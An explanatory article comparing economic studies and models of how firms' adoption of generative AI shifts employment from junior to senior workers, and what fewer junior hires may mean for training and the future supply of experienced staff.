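A new job title without new duties would be harder to detect. To look for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether words such as "assistant", "manager" and "director" became more or less common in the job titles of juniors and seniors at adopters, and found no meaningful change. They also compared the work experience of people in each group. If firms were calling inexperienced people senior, the average experience of their seniors should fall relative to non-adopters. The only difference they detected was among seniors, and it was too small to affect the results much.

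Revelio Labs' seniority measure is also harder to distort by changing job titles than a measure based on titles alone. It averages three scores, based on a person's current job, career history and age, and changing a title affects only part of one score.

The explanation also depends on who counts as senior. Hosseini and Lichtinger count everyone from "associate" upward, which can include people only a few years into their careers. If the 41-country study draws the line in a similar place, the growth it finds in senior employment may include many people who would not think of themselves as senior. Explanations that rely on decades of experience and judgment would then be less convincing than ones in which AI replaces the most junior work.

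### How the predictions differ

Several of these mechanisms could operate at the same firm. This table shows what each would do if it acted alone:

| Explanation | Junior hiring | Senior hiring | Wages | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does simple tasks | Falls | Changes little unless the firm grows | Junior pay comes under pressure | Lasts while AI is cheaper |
| AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge | Falls most in jobs that rely on formal learning | Rises where experience matters | Experience earns a higher premium | Lasts until AI can replace experience |
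| Seniors handle exceptions and check AI | Falls | Rises | Senior pay rises | Lasts while AI needs their help |
| Hiring is easier to cut than staff | Falls | Also falls, but affects a smaller part of the group | Little change | Hiring recovers once the firm reaches its new size |
| Seniors introduce AI | Little change | Rises | Pay rises for people with scarce AI skills | Fades after installation |
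| Promotions or new titles | May rise to refill posts | Little change, although the number of seniors rises | Promotions raise pay, but new titles may not | A single shift, unless promotions stay more frequent |

The wage predictions are hard to test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with AI exposure, while starting pay for older recruits rose modestly faster in exposed jobs, which fits higher demand for experience. But among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for young workers. These differences were all small. The data cover only base salary, so they exclude any bonuses or shares that firms may have used to reward experts.

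AI can also raise or lower wages by changing what a job requires, according to research by David Autor and Neil Thompson that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. If AI removes the easy parts of a job, fewer people may be qualified for what is left, so pay can rise while employment falls. If it removes the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay can fall. Junior pay can therefore stay steady even if AI takes over many junior tasks.

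*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* estimates junior and senior employment separately and finds that seniors account for most of the change, which counts against hiring costs as the main cause. Automation of simple junior tasks also can't fully explain the result unless something adds to senior work or the firm grows substantially. The shift of seniors toward exposed occupations suggests that firms want experienced people where AI is most useful, as the theories of tacit knowledge and hierarchies would predict. But firms may also need people in those occupations to introduce AI, and new job titles are likely to appear there.

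The study's model combines all changes in senior tasks into a single term, so an hour spent checking AI's answers counts the same as an hour spent installing it. The study's abstract reports employment but not hires, promotions, departures or wages. It also does not describe how senior employment changed from quarter to quarter after adoption, which would help distinguish a lasting need for judgment from a temporary need for people to set up the software.

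## Do other studies find the same pattern?

Most studies that separate workers by age or job level find that juniors have fared worse than seniors since ChatGPT's release. Few find that adopting AI makes a firm employ more seniors, which is the larger part of the 41-country result.

### Junior employment at US adopters

The closest comparison comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger, who followed about 65 million workers at 281,111 US firms from 2015 to March 2025, using LinkedIn profiles and job postings. Fewer than 4% of the firms had advertised for someone to implement generative AI, but these adopters accounted for 16% of employment.

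Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Adopters then fell behind, and after six quarters they had about 9% fewer juniors than if they had kept pace with non-adopters. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm also gave a fall of about 9%. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as a lost contract.

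Hosseini and Lichtinger also measured employment relative to the date when each firm first advertised for an AI specialist, so that no firm counted as an adopter before it had advertised. Junior employment showed no sign of a decline before that date, started to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

Senior employment also grew faster at adopters than at non-adopters, but it had done so since 2015, and the trend did not change after 2022. The US study therefore attributes none of the growth in senior employment to AI.

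The gap between juniors and seniors is nonetheless nearly the same in the two studies. The figures in Business Standard imply that junior employment at adopters in the 41 countries fell by 9.1% relative to senior employment (0.97 ÷ 1.067 = 0.909), and the US estimate is about 9%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the studies cover different firms, countries and periods.

The studies differ on how the gap between junior and senior employment arose. The average US adopter has about 41 juniors for every 59 seniors. If it loses 9% of its juniors and keeps the same number of seniors, its junior share falls by 2.3 percentage points, close to the 1.9-point fall in the 41-country study. But that firm would shrink by nearly 4%, whereas the affiliates in the 41-country study seem to have grown.

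Job postings also suggest that US adopters were cutting back on hiring. Their total postings fell relative to those of non-adopters from early 2023, which makes it less likely that they wanted juniors and couldn't find them. The drop also makes a large expansion of senior staff less likely, although the postings data do not distinguish junior jobs from senior ones.

The US results do include a similar shift of seniors toward exposed occupations. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones, while senior employment in the exposed occupations kept gaining. But the senior gains were under way by 2018, so AI can't have started them.

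### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations because they can't tell which firms use AI. Their data come from the payroll company ADP, which conceals the firms' identities. Their main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). Nearly half of this gap is growth that didn't happen, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

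Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%, similar to growth in less exposed work. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These totals may somewhat overstate growth, because the sample includes only firms that survived for more than five years.

The size of the shortfall may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger than average and to employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the ADP data grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

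The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They conflict in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew 7 points more slowly than others in the ADP data but 25 points faster in the survey. Some of this conflict may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the direction of their result probably holds more widely but that its size may not.

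An earlier paper by Chandar, who co-wrote the 41-country study, found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of employment. But that survey includes few people of any one age in any one occupation, so its estimates for young workers in exposed jobs are very noisy. Government employment records cover far more people, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Tucker's analysis of them shows a consistent pattern by workers' age and industries' exposure to AI.

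### Could interest rates, the pandemic or remote work explain it?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher borrowing costs discourage firms from expanding, and when a firm stops expanding, junior recruitment is often the first thing to stop.

However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates tend not to be the most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little work that a language model can do. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for this sensitivity, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Their sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

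Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether future AI adopters reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021. After an unexpected tightening, the future adopters' total employment grew slightly faster than that of other firms, and their junior employment was no different. This is useful evidence, but the interest rate increases of 2022 and 2023 were much larger and faster than those in the test period.

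Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. But removing computer occupations from the payroll data leaves the result for young workers essentially unchanged, and removing technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. This also counts against the explanation that the result comes from a 2022 change in US tax law, which stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment hadn't risen faster at adopters than at non-adopters before 2023, so adopters had no unusual growth in junior jobs to reverse.

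The pandemic affected exposed occupations well beyond the technology industry. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022, the fall had only reversed the earlier rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction alone would have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years. Their argument assumes that employment in 2018–2019 was normal, but exposed jobs may already have been growing unsustainably.

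Remote work also explains only part of the pattern in these data. Accounting for how often employers offer it reduces the gap from 18 to 15 points. The gap appears even in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The research mentioned earlier that gives remote work a much larger role used online profiles instead of payroll records.

Even if AI had no effect, a general hiring slowdown could reduce employment among workers aged 22 to 25 more in AI-exposed jobs than in other jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, while many people in less exposed jobs are already employed by then. But the same divergence appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where this difference in timing matters less.

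Accounting for education weakens the result more than accounting for any other factor. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant.

The smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI if graduate employment is weak because the pandemic disrupted education. But if it is weak because AI can do what graduates learned, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is closer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

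Differences between states are some evidence that AI is involved. The fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations was largest, at about 19%, in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, and smallest in the states that use it least. But states with heavy AI use may also have more remote work and more technology companies, which could explain the difference.

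### Why do two Danish studies disagree?

Bonin and colleagues, economists at Denmark's central bank, combined an official survey of firms' AI use with records of every wage payment in the country. Because Danish adopters were larger than non-adopters from the start, the researchers estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far it later departed from that trend, rather than comparing the two groups' employment directly. Employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 fell below its earlier trend by 6% more than at non-adopters after two years, and by 11% more by late 2025.

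Adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff were about 15% below their path by then, while larger adopters were still on theirs. The typical small adopter grew more slowly than the typical non-adopter, so a few collapsing businesses don't explain the average. The fastest-growing small adopters grew about as quickly as the fastest-growing non-adopters.

The number of employees who had been at their firm for less than two years fell about 24% below its path, as one would expect if firms were hiring less. The decline was sharper among young graduates and in exposed occupations, where employment at adopters ended about 25% below its path.

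Projecting growth from only two years is a weakness, especially when those years followed a pandemic. A small firm that grew by 8% a year in 2021 and 2022 and then returned to a normal 4% would be 11% below its projected path after three years, even if it never used AI. Non-adopters could have slowed down in the same way, but the two slowdowns would cancel out only if the non-adopters' earlier growth was equally unusual. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline.

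Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied the same country and found that AI chatbots had not changed earnings or hours for workers or workplaces two years after ChatGPT's launch. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces to official records, and their margins of error were narrow enough to rule out effects larger than 2%.

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement, since the gap Bonin and colleagues found nearly doubled after the first two years. Firm size may explain more of it. If large workplaces carry a lot of weight in an average, a decline among small ones will barely change it. The worker-level results would also miss people a firm never hired, though the workplace-level results should not.

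Bonin and colleagues also found that less detailed data can hide a change of this size. When they repeated their analysis with annual company accounts, the margin of error ran from a fall of 8% to a rise of 5%, so a study that used only those accounts could easily have reported no effect.

### Does the pattern extend to the rest of Europe?

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, used Revelio's data to compare large firms in the US and the European Union between January 2021 and October 2025. They grouped workers by job level and compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm. Early-career employment shrank in both regions after 2022, and more so in exposed occupations. After the researchers accounted for changes that affected whole firms, the declines were about the same size in both regions.

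Early-career losses were similar in Europe and the US, even though European workers use AI less. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) surveyed workers in the US and six European countries early in 2026 and found that 43% of Americans used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of Europeans. If early-career losses were proportional to AI use, Europe's would be about three-quarters as large as America's. The similar losses could mean that large European firms use AI about as much as large American ones, or that something else is hurting young workers in both places.

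Studies of single European countries give mixed results. A Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues, which Hosseini and Lichtinger summarize, used official employment records to compare occupations within the same employer. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 5.5% in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 rose slightly. In the UK, according to Bagnoli and colleagues, Klein Teeselink found that employment fell mainly in junior positions because firms hired less. But Finnish records covering the whole population showed no detectable difference between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

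### Why do executives and industry figures show so little?

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives reported that AI hadn't affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. That figure includes firms that don't use AI. If only the 69% of firms that use AI reported an effect, up to about one in seven of them did.

The question was about total employment, so the answers can't reveal a change in the mix of staff. An executive whose firm hired three fewer trainees and three more experienced analysts could accurately answer that AI had made no difference. Small changes in the total are also hard to notice. In the earlier example of an affiliate with 1,000 employees, AI added 39 jobs, which the managers might well have attributed to new customers.

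Executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees in the US expect it to increase employment by 0.5%. Executives at large firms expect bigger cuts than other executives do, although in Denmark the decline so far has been at small firms.

Bick and colleagues compared industries across 29 European countries and found that those with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth but no clear difference in employment. They found the same in the US. But industry figures also make a real effect on adopters' employment hard to detect. If adopters grow by 4% because of AI, an industry where adoption is 10 percentage points higher should have only 0.4% more employment. If adopters shrink by 11%, it should have about 1.1% less. Ordinary differences in growth between industries such as banking and hotels are much larger than either.

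The Danish results support this explanation. AI-exposed industries in Denmark lost employment, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the loss to AI adoption. The rest occurred because those industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

### Older workers are not the same as senior workers

*Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, used the Current Population Survey to see whether workers aged 55 and over still had a job a year later. Before ChatGPT's release, those in AI-exposed jobs were less likely to have stopped working than similar people in other jobs. That advantage has since nearly disappeared. For a typical older computer programmer, the predicted chance of stopping work within a year rose from 8.7% to 11.1%, while for a painter it rose only from 13.5% to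 13.7%.

Many of the additional programmers who stopped working were looking for another job, so early retirement doesn't explain the whole increase. The Center for Retirement Research cautions that other events, such as cuts to government research funding, may have hit exposed occupations especially hard.

This is compatible with growth in senior employment because "senior" in the 41-country study is a job level, not an age. A firm that hires ten experienced engineers in their thirties and lays off three in their sixties has seven more people in senior jobs, even though its oldest workers are worse off.

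The Boston College result is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, which groups people by age and finds no comparable shortfall among workers aged 50 and over. The Boston College study measures departures while the payroll study measures the number employed, so if more 60-year-olds leave but firms replace them with people in their fifties, the total need not fall. One result in the payroll study does fit the Boston College finding. Employment of people aged 50 and over grew 3.7 points more slowly in occupations where Claude use was one standard deviation higher, after accounting for whether people used it to automate or to complement their work. That result is no longer statistically significant with more recent data on Claude use.

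### How do the results compare?

This table uses the 41-country figures reported by Business Standard. A dash means the study has no main estimate for that group.

| Study | Juniors or young workers | Seniors or older workers | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* | −3% at adopters | +6.7% at adopters | Modest growth, but only suggestive evidence |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | −9% at adopters | Faster growth at adopters, with no change in trend after 2022 | – |
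| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs at ages 22–25 | No comparable shortfall | No widespread losses |
| Bonin and colleagues | Sharper fall among young graduates | – | 11% below path, with no fall at larger adopters |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | – | – | No effect on hours |
| Bagnoli and colleagues | Fall, especially in exposed jobs | Varies by occupation | – |
| Yotzov and colleagues | – | – | Nine in ten executives report no effect |
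| Bick and colleagues | – | – | No clear link across industries |
| Center for Retirement Research | – | More people over 55 leave exposed jobs | – |

The 19% in the payroll study and the 3% in the 41-country study measure different things. The 19% includes the effects of other shocks to AI-exposed occupations and the effects of AI on firms that haven't adopted it, such as a translation agency that stops hiring because its clients now use ChatGPT. The 3% comes from comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't, and it covers juniors in all occupations, including those that AI barely affects.

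The firms in the US study chose to invest in AI, while the foreign affiliates in the 41-country study probably use it because their parent company adopted it. If the affiliates use AI less intensively, that could explain their smaller loss of junior jobs. Country differences could also contribute, because junior losses in the 41-country study were somewhat larger in richer economies, and the US is one of the richest.

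Timing doesn't explain why the 41-country study found a smaller loss in junior employment. Its data run a year longer than Hosseini and Lichtinger's, and the gaps in the payroll and Danish studies have grown over time, so one would expect a larger loss. Timing matters more when comparing generative AI with the earlier forms of AI studied in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, which were associated with a larger share of junior workers.

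Firm size seems to matter more for total employment than for the balance between juniors and seniors. Small Danish firms that adopted AI shrank, larger ones stayed on their previous employment trend, and the multinationals' affiliates seem to have grown slightly. A large company may find it easier to win new customers with AI, while a small one may not replace someone who leaves. But size doesn't seem to protect juniors. The US adopters, which average 546 employees, lost junior jobs, and Bagnoli and colleagues found early-career losses at large firms.

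### Which half of the result do other studies support?

The decline of juniors relative to seniors has the broader support. It appears among US adopters, in US payrolls, in Swedish records and at large firms on both sides of the Atlantic. These studies aren't fully independent. Chandar worked on the payroll study and Klein Teeselink on the UK one, while Hosseini and Lichtinger rely on Revelio, as do Bagnoli and colleagues. But the payroll and Swedish data come from employers' records, so quirks of LinkedIn profiles can't explain the whole pattern.

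There is much less evidence that AI increases senior employment. Employment of over-50s rose slightly in exposed Swedish jobs, and the payroll study links AI use that complements workers to small employment gains at older ages. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Revelio Labs found in US job postings that demand for senior roles rose in more exposed occupations while demand for entry-level roles fell. But none of these results shows that adopting AI leads a firm to employ more seniors, and the US study that tested this most directly found no change in the trend.

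In the US, senior employment was already growing faster at future AI adopters than at other firms before 2023, while junior employment was not. If the same was true of multinationals' affiliates and the 41-country study's controls didn't fully remove the difference, its estimated 6.7% rise in senior employment would include growth unrelated to AI, and its estimated fall in the junior share would be too large. If adopters were instead expanding their junior and senior staff equally for other reasons, the estimated fall in the junior share would be correct, but the employment estimates for both groups would be too high. If that growth was 6.7%, AI's true effect would be zero for seniors and −9% for juniors, almost exactly the US result.

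AI could still have affected senior employment without breaking its trend. More than half of the US adopters are in information or professional services, and technology hiring slowed sharply after 2022. Senior employment at these firms might have slowed too if AI hadn't increased the demand for experienced staff. The 41-country study's finding may also be specific to multinationals, which can sell their AI-assisted output in dozens of countries and may need more senior staff to do so.

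## What happens to the supply of senior workers if firms hire fewer juniors?

A company can recruit senior staff from its competitors, but this doesn't add to the profession's total supply, which depends on training. In most white-collar work, people train for senior jobs by doing junior ones. Lawyers, for example, learn to advise clients by spending years reviewing contracts. If AI leads firms to hire fewer juniors now, there may be fewer seniors for any of them to hire in 15 or 20 years.

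*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* can't show how hiring fewer juniors will affect the supply of senior workers. It measures how many juniors and seniors firms employ today, and most of those seniors started work before generative AI existed.

### Why firms may train too few people

The economist Gary Becker explained that firms are reluctant to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere because a competitor can hire the worker afterward. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano argues that firms have avoided this problem by giving juniors work that earns the firm money while they learn. For example, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review.

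Suppose a junior costs a firm $100,000 a year, including the time seniors spend on training, and does routine work worth $110,000. The firm makes a profit even if the junior leaves as soon as the training ends. If AI can do the same work for $20,000, hiring the junior costs the firm an extra $80,000 a year. The firm could earn that back later by paying the trained worker less than the market rate, but a competitor that trained nobody can hire the worker away at the full rate. Each firm therefore does better by letting others train juniors, and if they all do this, the supply of seniors shrinks.

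In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model when training remains worthwhile. Juniors in the model can't afford training and can't credibly promise to pay for it later, so they work in exchange for it. AI makes that work less valuable, but it can also make fully trained people more productive, which leaves more profit to share. Rayo described these opposing effects to Kellogg Insight (2026) as "a race between the two".

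The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. *Training in the Age of AI* shows that if this ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter because seniors have less knowledge left to sell. In that case, further advances in AI could end the career path.

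For example, if a trained tax adviser produces $300,000 a year and a novice needs to produce $100,000 to outperform AI, the ratio of the two amounts is 3 and training is safe. If better AI raises the amount the novice needs to produce to $150,000, the ratio falls to 2. But if AI also raises the adviser's output to $450,000, the ratio returns to 3.

### How long would a shortage take to appear?

Suppose 100 people enter a profession each year, spend five years as juniors and 30 as seniors, and then retire. Firms then cut entry by a fifth, to 80 people a year, and keep it there:

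| Years after the cut | Juniors | Seniors | Change in seniors | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3,000 | – | 14.3% |
| 5 | 400 | 3,000 | 0% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 400 | 2,900 | −3.3% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 400 | 2,700 | −10% | 12.9% |
| 35 | 400 | 2,400 | −20% | 14.3% |

Suppose juniors take five years to become seniors, and a cut in hiring reduces the number who do so from 100 a year to 80, while 100 seniors retire each year. The number of seniors would stay the same for the first five years after the cut, then fall by 20 a year. The 41-country study follows even the earliest adopters for only about three years, which is too short for a shortage to appear in this example.

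The junior share falls at first and then returns to its original level, because the number of seniors eventually shrinks by the same proportion as the number of juniors. A recovery in the share could therefore mean either that firms are training more people again or that seniors have become scarce too.

Cutting entry by a fifth is a much larger change than the 3% fall in junior employment at adopters in the 41-country study. If a whole profession cut entry by 3%, it would have 1.5% fewer seniors after 20 years. If it cut entry by 9%, the size of the junior decline at US adopters, it would have 4.5% fewer. Demand for seniors may also rise. If every firm wanted 6.7% more of them, the profession in the table would need about 3,200, which is 500 more than it would have 20 years after cutting entry by a fifth.

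### Juniors can learn less without losing their jobs

A profession can also lose expertise while employing as many juniors as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside an expert and eventually become as skilled as that expert. The economy grows because the best experts each train several novices, while the least skilled train none.

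When AI takes over some routine tasks, each top expert needs fewer novices. The others find jobs with less skilled experts, so nobody is unemployed, but they learn less and later pass on less to their own novices. In the model,

output with automation ÷ output without it = initial gain × (novices per expert after ÷ novices per expert before)^(θ*t*)

where *t* is the number of generations since the change and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's numerical illustration, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output is 68% higher at first, 41% higher after one generation and 19% higher after two. After three, it is slightly lower than it would have been without automation.

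Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against knowledge that a lender can't verify or seize. The most they can do is work for free. The experts therefore ignore part of the future income that training novices creates, and they automate too much.

Some evidence suggests that people's colleagues affect how well they learn. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company in which younger engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. There is little evidence so far that AI is moving juniors to worse mentors. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but no systematic data on where displaced juniors go.

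The effect would reverse if AI let the best experts run enough extra projects to employ more novices in total. Ide's main model assumes that novices learn everything their expert knows, no matter how many novices share that expert. If novices learn more when they get more attention, a firm with fewer novices per expert might train each novice better.

### Can the same technology lead to two different outcomes?

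*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn from the tasks they perform. Firms can use AI to automate entry-level tasks or to help managers create new tasks that juniors can learn from. Because workers can take their skills to other firms in the industry, no firm has a reason to consider how its choice affects the supply of skills. An individual junior can't solve this by accepting lower pay, because one person's pay is too small to change what a firm automates.

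If learning on the job matters enough, the same technology can lead to either of two stable outcomes. In one, people learn a lot as juniors and become skilled managers, who create more tasks for the next juniors. In the other, AI does most or all of the entry-level work, so few people acquire the skills to create new tasks. Cheaper AI improves the first outcome but worsens the second, which can become a "human-capital trap" where nobody learns on the job.

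Firms earn about the same profits in either case, so workers bear nearly all the loss. Junior pay is higher when automation is extensive but incomplete than in the high-learning economy, so steady or rising junior wages would not prove that the training system is working well.

A general tax on AI could make things worse, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues instead recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing spending on new tasks at the same rate. A tax authority would struggle to separate the two uses when a firm has one AI subscription for both.

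### Output can fall even when markets work well

In these models, something prevents firms or workers from taking the full value of training into account. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can lower long-run output even without this problem. In its model, pay reflects what each worker adds to output, and young people can borrow freely. They choose between a career that requires experience, with low pay at first and higher pay later, and work that pays the same throughout life.

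When AI takes over junior tasks, it lowers junior pay because juniors have to compete with it, and raises senior pay because cheaper junior work makes each senior more productive. If AI is only just worth adopting, people earn the same total over their careers but receive more of it later. Since people prefer to be paid sooner, the career becomes less attractive.

Suppose a career pays $30,000 a year in the junior half and $60,000 in the senior half, and young people value a dollar of senior pay at 50 cents. If senior tasks account for two-thirds of the value of output and AI can do any junior task, the model gives

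senior pay = $60,000 ÷ √(1 − cost saving)

where the cost saving is how much cheaper AI is than juniors at their original pay. The table adds one year of junior pay and one of senior pay:

| Cost saving | Junior pay | Senior pay | Total | Value to a young person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| 5% | $28,500 | $61,600 | $90,100 | $59,300 |
| 40% | $18,000 | $77,500 | $95,500 | $56,700 |
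| 80% | $6,000 | $134,200 | $140,200 | $73,100 |

Some people could instead earn $40,000 a year throughout life in a steady job. To a young person, that job is also worth $60,000 ($40,000 plus half of $40,000), so before automation the two options are equally attractive. With a 5% saving, the steady job becomes the better choice. But it adds only $80,000 to output over the two years, while the career would have added about $90,000. Each person who switches therefore lowers output by about $10,000, while each person who stays in the career raises it by only about $100.

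If the cost saving is instead 80%, people who stay in the career produce much more, and the career is more attractive than before. At 40%, the career is less attractive but those who stay produce $5,500 more, so total output could rise or fall depending on how many people switch careers. The example keeps the discount on later pay fixed, whereas interest rates adjust in the full model. Asriyan and colleagues prove that automation always raises long-run output if it is productive enough.

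Hiring fewer juniors lowers output only after a delay. Just after firms adopt AI, the economy still has all the seniors it trained earlier, and cheaper junior work makes them more productive. Output therefore rises at first and falls only when a smaller generation of seniors replaces them, so early productivity gains don't rule out a later decline.

### Why would preventing the loss hurt someone?

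People who are already senior when AI arrives gain from it. In the example with a 5% saving, they now earn $61,600 instead of $60,000, and they earned $30,000 as juniors because AI had not yet lowered junior pay. A policy that stopped automation would take away the extra $1,600.

Asriyan and colleagues prove that no policy in their model can prevent the fall in output without leaving at least some workers worse off. Economists call this outcome Pareto efficient. It can still be unfair, since everyone who later enters the experience-based career is worse off than they would have been without this barely worthwhile automation. A government could reasonably decide that these workers' losses matter more than the gains of today's seniors.

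The result also depends on markets working perfectly. If firms can't recover the cost of training, or young people can't borrow, some policies might benefit everyone. But easier borrowing wouldn't necessarily reduce the loss. It would help people through the low-paid years, but it would also increase demand for loans and raise interest rates, which would make later pay worth less today.

### What does the evidence from robots show?

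Asriyan and colleagues tested their theory on industrial robots, which have been in use long enough to affect whole careers. They used US Census Bureau data from 1970 to 2020 to compare industries where robots could do mainly younger workers' tasks with industries where older workers' tasks were more exposed. They measured this difference by the correlation between workers' age and exposure to robots within each industry in 1980, and accounted for the industry's overall exposure.

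After 1980, employment fell by about 10% more in industries where exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated among younger workers. The average age of workers in these industries also rose. In separate survey data that followed people from one year to the next, wages grew faster in these industries, as one would expect if automation shifted pay toward later in a career.

These results fit the theory, but they don't show that young people avoided these industries because of the pay. Firms may have stopped hiring them. Import competition could also have caused part of the decline if it was strongest in industries with many young production workers.

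To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Asriyan and colleagues matched their model to the US in 1980. In this version, people choose between a career and staying out of the labor force. They found that robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones. If robots cut the cost of those tasks by 30%, total output, including unpaid work at home, rises by 2.6%. It would rise by 3.5% if people chose whichever option paid more over their lifetimes, regardless of when it paid. GDP, which excludes unpaid work, rises by about 0.5%.

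The model also predicts that an additional 4.5% of people leave the labor force. The share of American men aged 20 to 59 outside the labor force rose by 4.6 percentage points, from 10.4% in 1980 to 15.0% in 2019. Robots explain nearly all of this rise in the model, which may overstate their effect, since Asriyan and colleagues accept that other forces probably contributed.

One reason could be the study's interest rate of 10% a year, which is based on the cost of personal loans. At that rate, a dollar of pay 20 years from now is worth only 15 cents today. At 3%, it would be worth 55 cents, and young people would mind the delay much less.

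Other research also suggests that people can lose opportunities for promotion while wages rise. Knowledge at Wharton's *Automation doesn't just cut jobs, it slows career progression* reports that wage growth between 2000 and 2016 added about $16,100 to Americans' expected lifetime earnings, but a lower chance of moving into better-paid jobs offset almost $12,500 of that.

Generative AI could have a different effect from robots, because it changes office work more than factory work and its savings may be larger or smaller. The mechanism also requires senior pay to rise relative to junior pay, and wage studies of AI have so far found little change of that kind. Firms' hiring decisions therefore seem a more likely cause of the current fall in junior employment than young people's career choices.

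### Would a shortage correct itself?

If seniors become scarce, their pay should rise and attract more young people to the profession. Competition for junior posts might then lower junior pay until some firms found juniors worth hiring again. But few people can afford to work for almost nothing, and those hired would still need years to become seniors. Higher senior pay would also give firms more reason to automate senior tasks.

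AI might also help people learn faster. Suppose juniors in the profession that cut entry by a fifth could become seniors after three years instead of five. After 20 years there would be 2,860 seniors instead of 2,700, which makes up about half of the shortage. In the long run there would be 2,560 instead of 2,400, which makes up about a quarter. Even if every entrant were fully trained on the first day, 80 entrants a year with 35-year careers would produce 2,800 seniors, fewer than the original 3,000.

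It is also uncertain whether AI speeds up learning. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, who randomly assigned people to use AI and found that it reduced the skills they acquired. A person who gets help with a task may finish it sooner but learn less from it. Tools that explain their answers, or make learners try first, could have a different effect.

Senior jobs may require less experience if AI makes the work easier. Companies could then hire people directly into jobs that used to require years of training. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) include this possibility in a model of the labor market where AI can simplify tasks as well as speed them up or automate them. But in the model by Asriyan and colleagues, direct entry can make the fall in output worse, because people skip low-paid junior years that would have made them more productive.

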